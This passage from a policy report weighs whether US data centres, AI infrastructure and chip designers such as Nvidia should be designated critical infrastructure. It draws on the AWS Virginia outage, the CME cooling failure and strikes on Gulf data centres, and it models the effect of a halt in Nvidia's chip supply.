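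Engineers had restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., but the recovery caused nearly twelve more hours of trouble. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, tried to reconnect to too many at once, and jammed. AWS had no established procedure for this. New machines then started up without working network connections, so health checks kept failing and automatic failover moved traffic away from whole zones, which took healthy capacity out of service as well. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off the failover.

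Servers already running when the outage began kept running, but callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. The messaging service Signal and some of Amazon's own streaming went down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. The news aggregator Briefly's *AWS Disruption Exposes Fragility in Critical Cloud Infrastructure* reports that the outage affected thousands of companies in more than 60 countries.

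The fault also affected other regions. For about an hour and a half, some customers of an AWS data-analysis service could not run queries anywhere in the world, because the service checked their identities in Virginia. Afterwards AWS switched off the address software worldwide until it could fix the defect, which suggests that its other regions had been running the same flawed program.

It is hard to tell how much harm the outage did. AWS did not estimate its customers' losses or say which organisations' callers heard a busy tone, which could be dangerous at a hospital but would only be a nuisance at a shop. The outage affected a very large number of organisations, but there is little evidence that it did any of them lasting damage.

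### The CME halt

CME runs its markets from a data centre in Aurora, Illinois. It sold the building to CyrusOne, a data-centre company, in 2016 and leased space back for 15 years. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that CyrusOne admitted staff and contractors at the site failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather in late November 2025. The cooling system became overloaded, though the site never lost power. CME added that the first repair attempts made things worse and caused several chillers to fail.

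Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reported that CyrusOne first told clients about the developing problem at 4:19 a.m. on 27 November, Thanksgiving. CME announced that evening that it had halted its markets. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reported that temperatures inside the data centre had passed 38°C. CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because the available information suggested a short outage. CyrusOne restarted some chillers and brought in temporary cooling, and CME resumed trading after about ten hours. CyrusOne later added more backup cooling, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

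The halt stopped trading in futures on assets ranging from oil and gold to US government debt. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Malaysia's exchange, whose derivatives trade on CME's system, said trading would not resume that day, according to Markets Media. Term SOFR, a set of benchmark interest rates, was late on some distribution channels, according to The DESK's *CME Group outage boosts FMX’s case, BofA says*.

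Currency markets provide the best evidence of how the harm spread, because most currency trading takes place outside CME. Barthe, Frei and Maag (2026), in a study for the Swiss National Bank, found that trading continued with banks and on smaller venues but became much more expensive, mainly because traders could no longer see CME's futures prices. The gap between buying and selling prices for euros and dollars widened eightfold, and nearly thirtyfold among non-bank trading firms, according to *CME outage exposed FX market’s futures dependency, says SNB*. *CME outage sparks FX soul search* gives a lower range of two to four times for currencies with active futures, and puts currency futures at only about 2% of trading volume in the main currency markets. Dealers evidently relied on this small market to set prices in a much larger one, a dependence that ranking suppliers by size would not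 have revealed.

Thomas Texier, head of clearing at the London broker Marex, told Doherty and colleagues that traders had few other venues for CME's main futures.

No estimate covers the losses of all the traders involved. In its annual report for 2025, CME Group described the effect on its own business as "limited and not material". The halt happened on the day after Thanksgiving, when US trading is usually quiet. A ten-hour halt during a financial panic could have done far more damage, because investors use futures to protect themselves against falling prices.

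### What each incident implies for designation

| | Gulf strikes | Virginia outage | CME halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical point | Several buildings in one area | Control software that many buildings shared | One customer's dependence on one building |
| Duration | More than eight months | About 14½ hours | About 10 hours |
| Main route to recovery | Customers moved to other regions | Engineers repaired the software | The operator restored cooling |
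| Spread of harm | Banks and other firms in the Gulf | Thousands of organisations, mostly for hours | Financial markets in several countries |

The Gulf strikes make a case for designating physical sites, if officials treat a group of neighbouring sites as one asset. AWS had designed its regions to survive the loss of one zone, so a list of individually critical buildings might have included none of AWS's. The region failed when several zones failed together. Designation could also bring air defence, which governments normally provide and companies cannot easily buy. Emirati officials have discussed placing drone defences near data centres and building new data centres underground, Hindustan Times reports. The argument is weaker in the United States, where sites are much further from any likely attacker, though a flood or a regional power failure could also disable neighbouring buildings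 together.

Software caused the Virginia outage, so an inspector who checked the buildings' generators and fences would not have found the fault. Only designating AWS itself, rather than its buildings, would have covered the software. A regulator probably would not have found a defect that AWS's own engineers had missed, but it could have asked whether AWS had rehearsed restarting its server-management system and why customers in other regions depended on systems in Virginia to confirm their identities. Information-sharing, one of the usual benefits of designation, would add less here because AWS already commits to publishing a report after any outage with broad and significant effects on customers.

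The CME halt is a poor argument for designating whole colocation companies. The Aurora building mattered so much because of one tenant, and the same cooling fault in a building full of backup servers might have gone unnoticed. Designating CyrusOne would have covered all its other buildings too. Designating only the Aurora site would be more precise, but it could soon be out of date, because CME Group plans to move its markets to a private region of Google's cloud. The critical point would then move from a colocation provider to a cloud provider.

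Regulators could instead work through CME, which they already supervise and which chose not to use its backup. They could set a time limit after which an exchange must switch sites, whatever its landlord expects. But CME made its decision on poor information about a building it did not run, and authority over CME alone would not let a regulator examine how CyrusOne trains its staff or reports a developing fault.

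Investors put pressure on CyrusOne. Goldman Sachs paused a $1.3 billion bond sale for the company, and Citigroup noted that data-centre leases can let tenants leave after certain failures, including cooling problems, according to Energy Connects. This is a reasonable argument that the market can discipline operators without designation, but tenants and lenders respond to their own losses. Currency traders who had no contract with CyrusOne paid more that day, while CME found its own losses immaterial. Neither company had to bear the full cost of the failure, which is the strongest reason for governments to get involved.

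A cooling failure at one of Equinix's busiest buildings, where many customers connect to one another, could interrupt all of them, and no single customer could prevent the wider damage by moving its own computers. None of the incidents involved a failure of this kind. The case for designating a colocation site is stronger for these buildings than for Aurora, where CME switching to its backup would have kept most of the markets open.

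### Whether other sites can take over

The main objection to designating any data centre is that others can replace it. Whether they can depends partly on how many sites share the work. If a provider spreads its work evenly over twenty equal sites and one fails, the other nineteen can carry everything as long as each was no more than 95% full. With three sites, each must be no more than two-thirds full. To survive the loss of two sites out of three, as in the UAE, each would have to be no more than one-third full, and few companies would pay to leave that much equipment idle. A large country with many sites can therefore afford spare capacity much more easily than a small one. Customers in a small country may have to use sites abroad, which the law does not always allow. The UAE normally has strict rules on keeping data in the country, but it let some organisations move theirs out after the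 strikes.

Spare capacity helps only customers who have prepared to use it. AWS reported that most of its Gulf customers had resumed operating elsewhere, and Amazon said "a large number" had moved from Bahrain, but neither gave a percentage. The Bahrain statement probably also overstates how prepared customers were. AWS began advising them to leave when it lost the first zone in March, and the region stayed up until April, so they had weeks to copy their data. A sudden loss of the whole region would have caught many more of them unprepared.

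Customers who had not moved in time risked losing their data. The database company MongoDB told users in its *Impaired Cluster Operations* notice that systems in Bahrain could not move to another region and that data held only there could not be recovered. AWS's announcement in September made that loss permanent.

Preparation did not always work, either. CME had a backup site but did not use it. In Virginia, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though the copies fell out of sync with the originals. Customers who planned to start new servers in a healthy part of Virginia could not, because the fault blocked new servers from starting. AWS's own customer-support site switched to another region as intended, but then locked out legitimate users because a related system was sending it bad data. Counting the customers with backup plans would therefore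 overstate how many could keep working. InfoQ (2025) reported that the AWS outage set off a debate among engineers about running services in several regions at once.

AI computing is probably harder to replace than the computing that failed in these incidents. It is already scarce, so a customer who loses thousands of AI chips may find no others to rent. AI data centres also tend to be far larger than the cloud sites that Iran hit, so losing one removes more capacity. OpenAI had planned to take 1 gigawatt of a 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, although that deal appears to have stalled. Hindustan Times puts the cost of AI capacity at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so a full backup for OpenAI's share would have cost at least another $50 billion.

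Chips used to train AI models are a large potential reserve. Many can also run finished models, so a developer that lost a site could pause training elsewhere and use those chips to serve its customers. It could also temporarily limit heavy use or offer a smaller model. How well the switch from training would work depends on whether the same company controls both sets of chips and has already copied its models to the second site. None of the three incidents tested this.

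### AI training and AI services in use

Training a model means adjusting it over weeks or months on large amounts of data, and an interruption mainly causes delay. Developers save their progress at intervals, so they can resume from the last saved copy if it survives and they can find enough chips. During the Virginia outage, a training run already under way on its own servers could probably have continued, as long as it did not need DynamoDB or new machines. Physical destruction could set a developer back by many months, but it would be hard to call that a national emergency, because most of the loss would still fall on the developer, its investors and customers waiting for a better model.

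An interruption to AI services is more urgent than an interruption to training, because people lose a tool they are using. The Virginia outage would have disrupted these services more than training, since a service that needed extra servers for the morning's users could not have started them. An AI service can also fail while its chips are working, if users cannot sign in or the model cannot reach a database. Protecting the buildings that house AI chips would therefore not be enough to keep the service running.

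How serious such a failure would be depends on what essential services would do without AI, and the three incidents provide almost no evidence about that. They show that banks, call centres and exchanges depend on data centres. The Gulf banks lost apps and phone lines, and CME lost its trading system. But none of the companies' accounts mentions an essential service that stopped because an AI model was unavailable.

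Using AI is also different from depending on it. A bank whose AI assistant fails can have staff answer the phones, much as Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank sent its customers to branches. But a bank can't fall back on staff or branches it has already cut. To judge whether AI services are critical, officials would need to know how long hospitals, utilities and banks could work without them, and whether those organisations have practised doing so. Surveys that only count how many of them use AI don't measure either.

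## The 2026 proposals to make AI and data centres a US critical infrastructure sector

No US agency is in charge of protecting data centres as an industry. Between April and August 2026, witnesses in Congress and two Washington policy groups proposed to change that by creating a new critical infrastructure sector. Their proposals ranged from a sector covering only the largest AI data centres to one that would run from chip design to the services that deliver AI to users.

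### Three proposals of different scope

The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee took up the question on 29 April 2026. According to the committee's notice, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026), the purpose was to find out whether DHS had the powers, resources and structure to defend communications and IT systems. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that the chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that current policy left unclear which agency should understand the risks to data centres or lead the response to an attack.

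Three of the four witnesses wanted data centres to have a clearer status. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, suggested a sector combining data centres with cloud providers, because the same companies often own both. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association, saw a benefit in giving data centres their own coordinating council. Samuel Visner, who chairs a body that shares threat information among space companies, said it was "absolutely necessary" to protect data centres as critical infrastructure. Scott Algeier, who runs a similar body for the IT industry, took no position on a new sector. No data-centre company or chip designer testified.

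In written testimony, Montgomery (2026) said that AWS, Microsoft and Google together hold 63% of the data-centre market. The figure makes more sense as a share of cloud computing, because all three are cloud providers and lease some of their data-centre space from other companies. It is therefore better evidence for bringing cloud providers into the sector than for protecting colocation companies such as Equinix.

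In June the American Security Project proposed making AI data centres the 17th sector. It would include only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, the threshold in Executive Order 14318, which President Trump issued in July 2025 to speed up permits. Most colocation buildings are smaller and house ordinary business computers, so much of Equinix's business would probably fall outside the sector. So would CME's building in Aurora, because it housed an exchange and not AI chips.

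In August, ARI proposed the widest version of the sector, covering four activities: developing models, running computing facilities, designing and manufacturing chips, and delivering AI services to users. ARI would also have the government identify systemically important entities within the sector, a step the other proposals leave out. It defines the sector by "primary purpose", which suits a company like OpenAI but is a poor fit for Amazon, which does a great deal besides AI. But the definition covers facilities as well as organisations, so Amazon's AI data centres could belong to the sector even if Amazon as a whole did not.

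| Proposal | Scope | Nvidia | Equinix | Systemically important entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing witnesses, April | Data centres, with cloud providers in Montgomery's version | Outside | Inside | Not part of the proposal |
| American Security Project, June | Large AI data centres | Outside | Mostly outside | Not part of the proposal |
| ARI, August | Models, computing facilities, chips and delivery of AI services | Inside | Inside where its sites are built for AI | Government would identify them |

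### CISA's sector test, applied to data centres

The four-part test that ARI describes condenses a five-part test in a report that CISA wrote and the Department of Homeland Security (2021) sent to President Biden. A proposed sector must meet all five criteria: it is a logical collection of assets, it provides a common function, disrupting it could be debilitating, it faces risks that existing arrangements do not fully address, and its members need a partnership beyond the ones they already have. CISA treats whether a sector meets them as a judgement to make with other agencies and the industry.

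Data centres are a logical collection, since they combine computers with power, cooling, network connections and physical security. Deciding which facilities to include is harder. Hospitals and universities have server rooms that few people would want to call national infrastructure. A size threshold would exclude those, but it could also exclude small buildings that are very important. ARI warns that data-centre traffic passes through a limited number of internet exchange points and "carrier hotels", buildings where many companies connect their networks. An attack on one of these sites could cut off several AI data centres at once, and a 100-megawatt threshold would exclude most of these sites.

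Data centres also have an easily identified common function, which is to house and run the computers that other organisations use. This function is not one of CISA's 55 national critical functions, but the test doesn't require it to be.

The test of debilitating impact applies to the whole sector, not to individual buildings. If a large share of US data centres stopped working, banks, telephone companies and government offices would stop too, so data centres in general pass easily. It is less certain that a sector limited to AI data centres would pass. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" government uses of AI, in which the output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people or national security. That count does not show how long the agencies could manage without the systems.

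Existing rules leave some risks unaddressed. The federal programme FedRAMP sets security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use, but it does not cover commercial data centres that serve privately owned utilities or hospitals. Risks to the power grid are another gap. According to the American Security Project, data centres have unexpectedly disconnected from the eastern and Texas grids, forcing grid authorities to change how they model and monitor these facilities. A grid has to keep supply and demand in balance, so suddenly losing a very large customer can destabilise it much as losing a power station can. Separate authorities oversee the water, the electricity and the computers, and none is responsible for how a failure in one would affect the others. However, this part of the test requires only that existing rules do "not fully address" the risks, and few industries would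 fail it.

The main dispute is whether a new partnership is needed. ARI asks whether an industry would benefit from the coordination that designation brings, which nearly any industry could claim. CISA's stricter wording requires a need that existing arrangements do not meet. Data centres already fall partly under the IT and communications sectors, so supporters of a new sector have to show that those two are not enough. Montgomery provides some evidence for this. The two sectors' joint task force with CISA on supply-chain risks expired in January 2026, and DHS had not revived it by late April. However, that is as much a reason to renew the task force as to create a sector.

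Data centres as a whole therefore pass the first four questions and arguably the fifth. ARI's proposed sector has more trouble with the first question, because a chip designer and a chatbot company provide a common function only in a loose sense. This probably would not rule the sector out, since the existing IT sector also combines hardware makers and software companies.

### Why space and the bioeconomy did not become sectors

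The 2021 report recommended evaluating two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy (biotechnology and related industries). Biden added neither when he issued NSM-22 in 2024. According to ARI, senior officials said a separate space sector did not make sense because space was already so much a part of "many different sectors", and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Biden also declined to create a sector for cloud computing, which disappointed some experts, CyberScoop reported. That decision is the closest precedent for the data-centre proposals, which came only two years later.

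ARI argues that AI is different because no existing authority manages its risks on the scale required, whereas the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission already oversee much of the space industry. ARI adds that AI faces threats that other sectors do not, such as the corruption of training data, the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and "distillation", in which a rival copies a model by querying it repeatedly.

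The regulatory argument is sound, but it doesn't address the reason officials gave for refusing to make space its own sector. They objected that space systems were spread across many sectors, and ARI says the same of AI. Much of its paper describes how banks, utilities, the armed forces and federal agencies have built AI into their work. If being spread across sectors was a reason to manage space risks within existing ones, it is at least as good a reason to manage AI risks that way. The officials may have been wrong about space, which both Montgomery and Visner think should have its own sector.

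The argument from unique threats works for AI models but not for the buildings where they run, since floods, power cuts, intruders and faulty cooling threaten any data centre. The argument therefore does little to support the American Security Project's narrower proposal, which must rely on the regulatory gap instead. Some of the threats ARI cites also fit poorly with the legal definition of critical infrastructure, which concerns the "incapacity or destruction" of a system. Stealing a model's weights may seriously harm national security, but the model keeps running. Corrupted training data fits the definition better, since it could make a widely used model unreliable.

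### What designation would change

The most definite change would be the creation of a lead agency, or SRMA, with duties that Congress set out in the 2021 defence act. The agency would have to assess the sector's risks, recommend security measures, share information about threats, help during incidents, and take part in planning and exercises. If hackers got into the cooling controls at one colocation company, for example, the agency would have to warn the others and ask the intelligence agencies who was behind it. Today, people in the IT and communications sectors could each assume that the other sector was doing this.

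ARI wants the intelligence agencies to produce formal estimates of the risks to AI and share them with companies where the law allows. It also wants AI included in the national risk management plan that goes to the president every two years. The American Security Project proposes a permanent group of the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centres. The agencies would have to map how these systems depend on each other and test them together in simulated attacks. This could be the most useful part of its proposal, since a data-centre operator has no authority to inspect the water utility that supplies its cooling system.

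Designation also brings free services. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists help responding to incidents and staying in operation, security software, tailored threat intelligence, and access to a federal programme that monitors networks for weaknesses. Amazon and Nvidia can afford most of this, so smaller operators would gain more. The exception is threat intelligence, because companies cannot buy classified information. Data centres already fall partly under two sectors, so their owners can probably get some of these services now.

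Agencies also use the sectors to decide who comes first when resources are short. ARI would have the lead agency coordinate financing, faster permits and the use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put certain orders ahead of others. These powers already exist, and designation would mainly give one agency the job of arguing for their use on behalf of AI suppliers. Giving a data centre priority for generator diesel after a hurricane would make another customer wait, and ARI does not discuss who that should be.

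### Binding standards and incident reporting

Designation alone would not require data centres to meet any security standard. The American Security Project says SRMAs can set minimum requirements, but their duties under the 2021 law extend only to recommending measures. CISA has no separate power to regulate data centres. There is also no federal rule on background checks for people who work in AI data centres, which the American Security Project blames partly on the lack of a sector. Even after designation, Congress or a regulator would still have to write one.

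ARI also asks Congress for a CISA task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres, and then develop enforceable standards with the companies. At the hearing, Montgomery listed measures that such standards could cover, including a safe distance between the building and areas open to the public, protection against drones, and checks on suppliers, according to the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2026). Several of these are much cheaper to include in a new building than to add to an old one, so delay is costly while companies are building so many data centres.

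The American Security Project also suggests that, as an alternative to presidential action, Congress could pass H.R. 5927, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act. According to its own description, the bill would extend the Defense Production Act to designated AI infrastructure projects. This might help a data centre get a transformer sooner, but it is no substitute for a lead agency or a coordinating council.

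Both groups expect designation to bring AI suppliers under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), under which CISA plans to require reports of cyber incidents and ransom payments. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would apply to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected to the draft's breadth, cost and overlap with other reporting rules.

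CISA missed its September 2026 target for the final CIRCIA rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). Reporting under CIRCIA is voluntary until the rule takes effect, and nobody outside the government will know exactly which companies it covers until CISA publishes it.

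A new sector may not be needed for incident reporting. The draft rule exempts some smaller organisations, but not those that meet the criteria for a particular sector. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains that any organisation meeting those criteria would have to report, even if it did not belong to that sector. Nvidia and Equinix are both large and plausibly belong to the IT sector, so the rule would probably cover them without further designation. A 17th sector could cause confusion at first, because CISA based the draft on existing sector plans, many of them from 2015, and AI has no such plan.

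CIRCIA also covers only cyber incidents, so it probably would not have required reports on the Gulf strikes, the Virginia outage or the CME halt. A government that wanted to learn from failures like these would need a broader reporting rule.

### Objections to a new sector

Algeier told the subcommittee that data centres were "integrated already into the critical infrastructure discussions". His organisation, the Information Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center, has set up a special interest group for data-centre providers. If existing arrangements work, a new sector would mostly add meetings, and a company like Microsoft could sit on the IT, communications and data-centre councils at once.

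The best reply is that Algeier's group lets companies share information but does not make any agency responsible for them. Ogles's complaint was about government, so an industry group cannot resolve it. Algeier himself told the same hearing that cuts at CISA had weakened companies' ability to respond to attacks, and he asked for a return to formal collaboration. The 2021 report allows for new subsectors, so CISA could set up a data-centre subsector within IT, with its own council and a named official in charge. None of the three proposals explores this compromise, which would address most of Ogles's complaint without requiring anyone to decide what counts as AI.

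Matt Hayden, a former DHS official who now works for the defence contractor General Dynamics Information Technology, predicts that agencies would fight over which of them leads the new sector. He told CyberScoop that attempts to create a space sector had run into this problem, because every agency has to accept the one in charge. The Commerce and Treasury departments have both taken prominent roles in AI policy under Trump, so either could object to CISA leading. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's paper, replied that CISA makes the most sense because it already leads eight sectors and has experience with problems that affect more than one of them. The American Security Project also chose CISA. Neither group's choice binds the departments, but a president who wanted a new sector could settle the dispute, and some existing sectors have two lead agencies.

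A wider sector would probably make this fight worse. A sector covering only data centres would mainly concern DHS and the Department of Energy. ARI's version would also include chip manufacturing, where the Commerce Department has run subsidies and export controls, and AI models that the Pentagon uses for military planning.

Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk centre, doubts that adding a sector would achieve much by itself. He told CyberScoop that the existing 16 are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". An older brief from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, called critical infrastructure policy "a rickety construction" unfit for regulating AI. CISA's record supports these criticisms. According to Montgomery's testimony, GAO told CISA in 2021 to assess whether its help for the communications sector was effective, and CISA had still not done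 so. CISA gave GAO an updated plan for that sector in September 2025, but the latest version the public can find is from 2015.

This is a serious objection to a new sector under CISA, because CISA has done the same job poorly for a closely related industry. But Kolasky does not oppose designation, and he expects data-centre operators and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive it eventually. He argues that the government must also understand how each of the other sectors depends on AI, which an AI council could not do for those sectors.

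CISA may also lack the staff to support a new sector. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and that Trump's budget for the next year proposed cutting up to another $707 million and as many as 766 posts. The losses were worst in the work a new sector would need. Montgomery cites press reports that the division that works with companies and other partners had lost up to 95% of its staff.

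The administration has since partly reversed course. In June 2026 CISA began hiring 329 people, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin later told lawmakers that it would recruit roughly 600 over the following year (MeriTalk, *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*). In September about 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). CISA is also looking for general infrastructure experts rather than advisers who specialise in one sector (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Hiring generalists is sensible for an understaffed agency, but it is a poor way to start a sector whose members know far more about their technology than the government does.

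Supporters can reply that designation would give CISA a reason to ask for more money, and the American Security Project's proposal includes more funding and staff. Without the money, companies might get a lead agency that lacked the resources to respond to them. That could be worse than the present arrangement, because other agencies would assume that CISA was handling the problem.

### ANCHOR-CI as an alternative

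DHS may already have a way to bring AI suppliers into its planning without a new sector. In July 2026 it launched the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience (ANCHOR-CI), which replaces the council under which companies and officials used to meet in confidence. According to Montgomery, after DHS suspended the old council, industry leaders cancelled meetings and refused to share the findings of a cybersecurity working group.

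Hayden says that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA call meetings on new threats at short notice, with whichever companies it needs. It also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The director could bring Nvidia and Equinix into the IT sector's work without waiting for the president to rewrite NSM-22 or for Congress to pass a bill. If a flaw appeared in the software that runs Nvidia's chips, CISA could gather Nvidia, the cloud providers and the largest colocation companies within days, even though any sector classification would separate them.

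This flexibility suits the way CISA's leaders now think. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, acting director Nick Andersen has said that the agency is moving away from classifying whole industries as critical and towards identifying the particular systems that matter most. He regards AI as a capability that depends on infrastructure, and said that the things that make it work, such as data centres and communications networks, "are probably critical". That makes a data-centre sector easier to defend than the sector ARI proposes, though Andersen would apparently prefer to pick out particular sites and systems. DHS has tried to list critical assets before, with poor results.

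ANCHOR-CI has weaknesses as a substitute. Adding a company to a sector does not make it a systemically important entity or give any agency responsibility for the rest of its industry. The arrangement also depends on the goodwill of DHS, which ended the previous one in a single decision. Kolasky considers it an open question whether the new structure will work better than the old one.

It also lacks liability protection. DHS can arrange for companies to talk in private, but only Congress can protect them from lawsuits over what they share. If Equinix told CISA about an intrusion that it had been slow to notice, its customers might later use that admission to claim damages, so Equinix's lawyers would have good reason to advise against telling CISA.

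The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection to companies that share technical signs of an attack and methods of defence. The law lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has revived it only for short periods. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Even if Congress renews it, the law probably would not protect a data-centre operator that disclosed a badly designed cooling system or its dependence on a single supplier of transformers, because it was written for cyber threats.

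### Congress and the president since August

The House has voted to renew the information-sharing law until 2035 in section 1706 of its annual defence bill. The section would also add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure to the law, but it would not create a sector for AI. In a letter of 1 November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep the section in the final bill. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by then, after a vote to open debate failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, will not agree to a long renewal without a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The dispute affects how much data-centre owners can safely tell the government, though it has little to do with data centres themselves.

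Members of Congress have focused more on how data centres affect their neighbours than on what happens when one fails. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, whose Virginia district has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, introduced four bills in September 2026. They would make the companies pay for their own energy and require measurements of their water and power use, according to News India Times' *Virginia Congressman Suhas Subramanyam Introduces National Data Center Plan* (2026). The package also calls for a review of national security effects before construction. Such a review could lead to better sites, for example by discouraging companies from building too many data centres in one place, but it would not help with existing ones.

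Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans to combine several proposals into one "mega" bill after Democrats take control in January 2027 (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). It would cover electricity costs, water, the return of land after use, and secrecy agreements between developers and public officials. The provisions on secrecy agreements could conflict with critical infrastructure policy, which often keeps details of a site's weaknesses confidential. Because its separate parts have so much support, the bill would be a natural place to add security standards, but Landsman has not announced any.

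The president could create a sector without Congress by amending or replacing NSM-22, which has been under review since March 2025. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that CISA pledged in October 2026 to support White House work on a National Risk Register. Such a register could include the loss of a major cloud region or a shortage of AI chips, whatever sector the suppliers belonged to. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a wider effort to protect critical infrastructure and modernise federal systems. It is unclear whether that effort will change the list of 16 sectors.

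## Nvidia and the case for designating chip designers

Creating a sector for AI would not settle whether Nvidia belongs on the list of systemically important entities, which depends on how much harm a failure at Nvidia would do. The risk of tampering makes a much stronger case for designation than the risk of a halt in supply. If someone tampered with Nvidia's drivers, firmware or designs, chips that customers already own could fail or leak data within days, whereas a halt in the supply of new chips would do harm only slowly.

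### A halt in new chips

The effect of a halt can be estimated from how fast AI computing power grows and how much of the growth Nvidia provides. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power normally grows by a factor of g each year, and Nvidia provides a share s of what is added. Set today's stock at 1. After t years it would normally reach g^t, an addition of g^t − 1. If Nvidia shipped nothing in that time, the other chip designers would still add their share, (1 − s)(g^t − 1). The world would then have this fraction of the computing power it would otherwise have had:

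[1 + (1 − s)(g^t − 1)] / g^t

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that similar growth was likely in 2026. This makes g about 3. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that Nvidia supplied about 62% of the computing power added in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a later cut in its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which raises Nvidia's share to about 65%.

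With g = 3 and s = 0.65, a six-month halt would leave the world with 73% of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had, and a one-year halt would leave it with 57%. Total computing power would still grow by about a quarter during the six-month halt, instead of by nearly three quarters, and would end up about three and a half months behind schedule.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI puts average growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 4.1. The six-month result is 75% at the low end of that range and 67% at the high end. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and measures chips by their rated speed. The formula also assumes that growth is steady, that no chips wear out, and that rivals sell only what they would have sold anyway. It covers the whole world, so the effect on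 the United States could be larger or smaller.

Users would not feel the shortage immediately, because delivered chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point, assuming a delay of one or two quarters. Operators could therefore have kept switching on new machines for three to six months after Nvidia's last delivery. The delay may be getting shorter. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it took only weeks.

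A halt would hurt fast-growing companies most. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about as fast in 2026. Without new Nvidia chips, they might have to postpone models or turn customers away. Smaller users would mostly face higher prices. Tight supply had already raised the cost of renting AI chips by about 30% by May 2026.

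A hospital or utility that needed AI could probably still get it, because a lot of AI computing goes to less urgent work. In mid-2025, around half of Meta's AI computing went to recommending posts and advertisements to its users. In a severe shortage, the owners of the chips could move some of that computing to essential services, though they might not unless a government paid or ordered them to.

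### Whether rivals could fill the gap

Rivals could do little to help in the first few months. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes the part of a chip that does the calculations about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and joins it to the memory about eight weeks before. Even if Google or AMD took over Nvidia's orders on the first day, their extra chips would take about four months to ship. After that, the formula probably overstates the damage, because Nvidia would no longer be buying most of the scarce memory that rivals need.

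A small test of this came in April 2025, when the US government blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion, according to The Independent's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*. Epoch AI estimates that H20 deliveries fell from about 362,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 17,000 in the third. Over the same period, the total computing power Nvidia supplied rose by about 40%.

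Nvidia had given the H20's share of TSMC's production to other products. When the government relented in July, making more H20s could have taken nine months, because TSMC's factories were full (Sims, in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*). Other products can therefore take over freed capacity quickly, but a chip that loses its capacity may take a long time to regain it. If all of Nvidia stopped for three months, its customers might be short of chips for much longer. The H20 provided only about 3% of the computing power Nvidia supplied in early 2025, so the episode is little evidence of how well rivals could replace Nvidia's entire supply.

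Some customers could switch from Nvidia more easily than others. Google holds more AI computing power than any other company, mainly because of chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and OpenAI has a supply agreement with AMD. These companies have the engineers to rewrite their software for a different chip and enough money to attract other chip designers.

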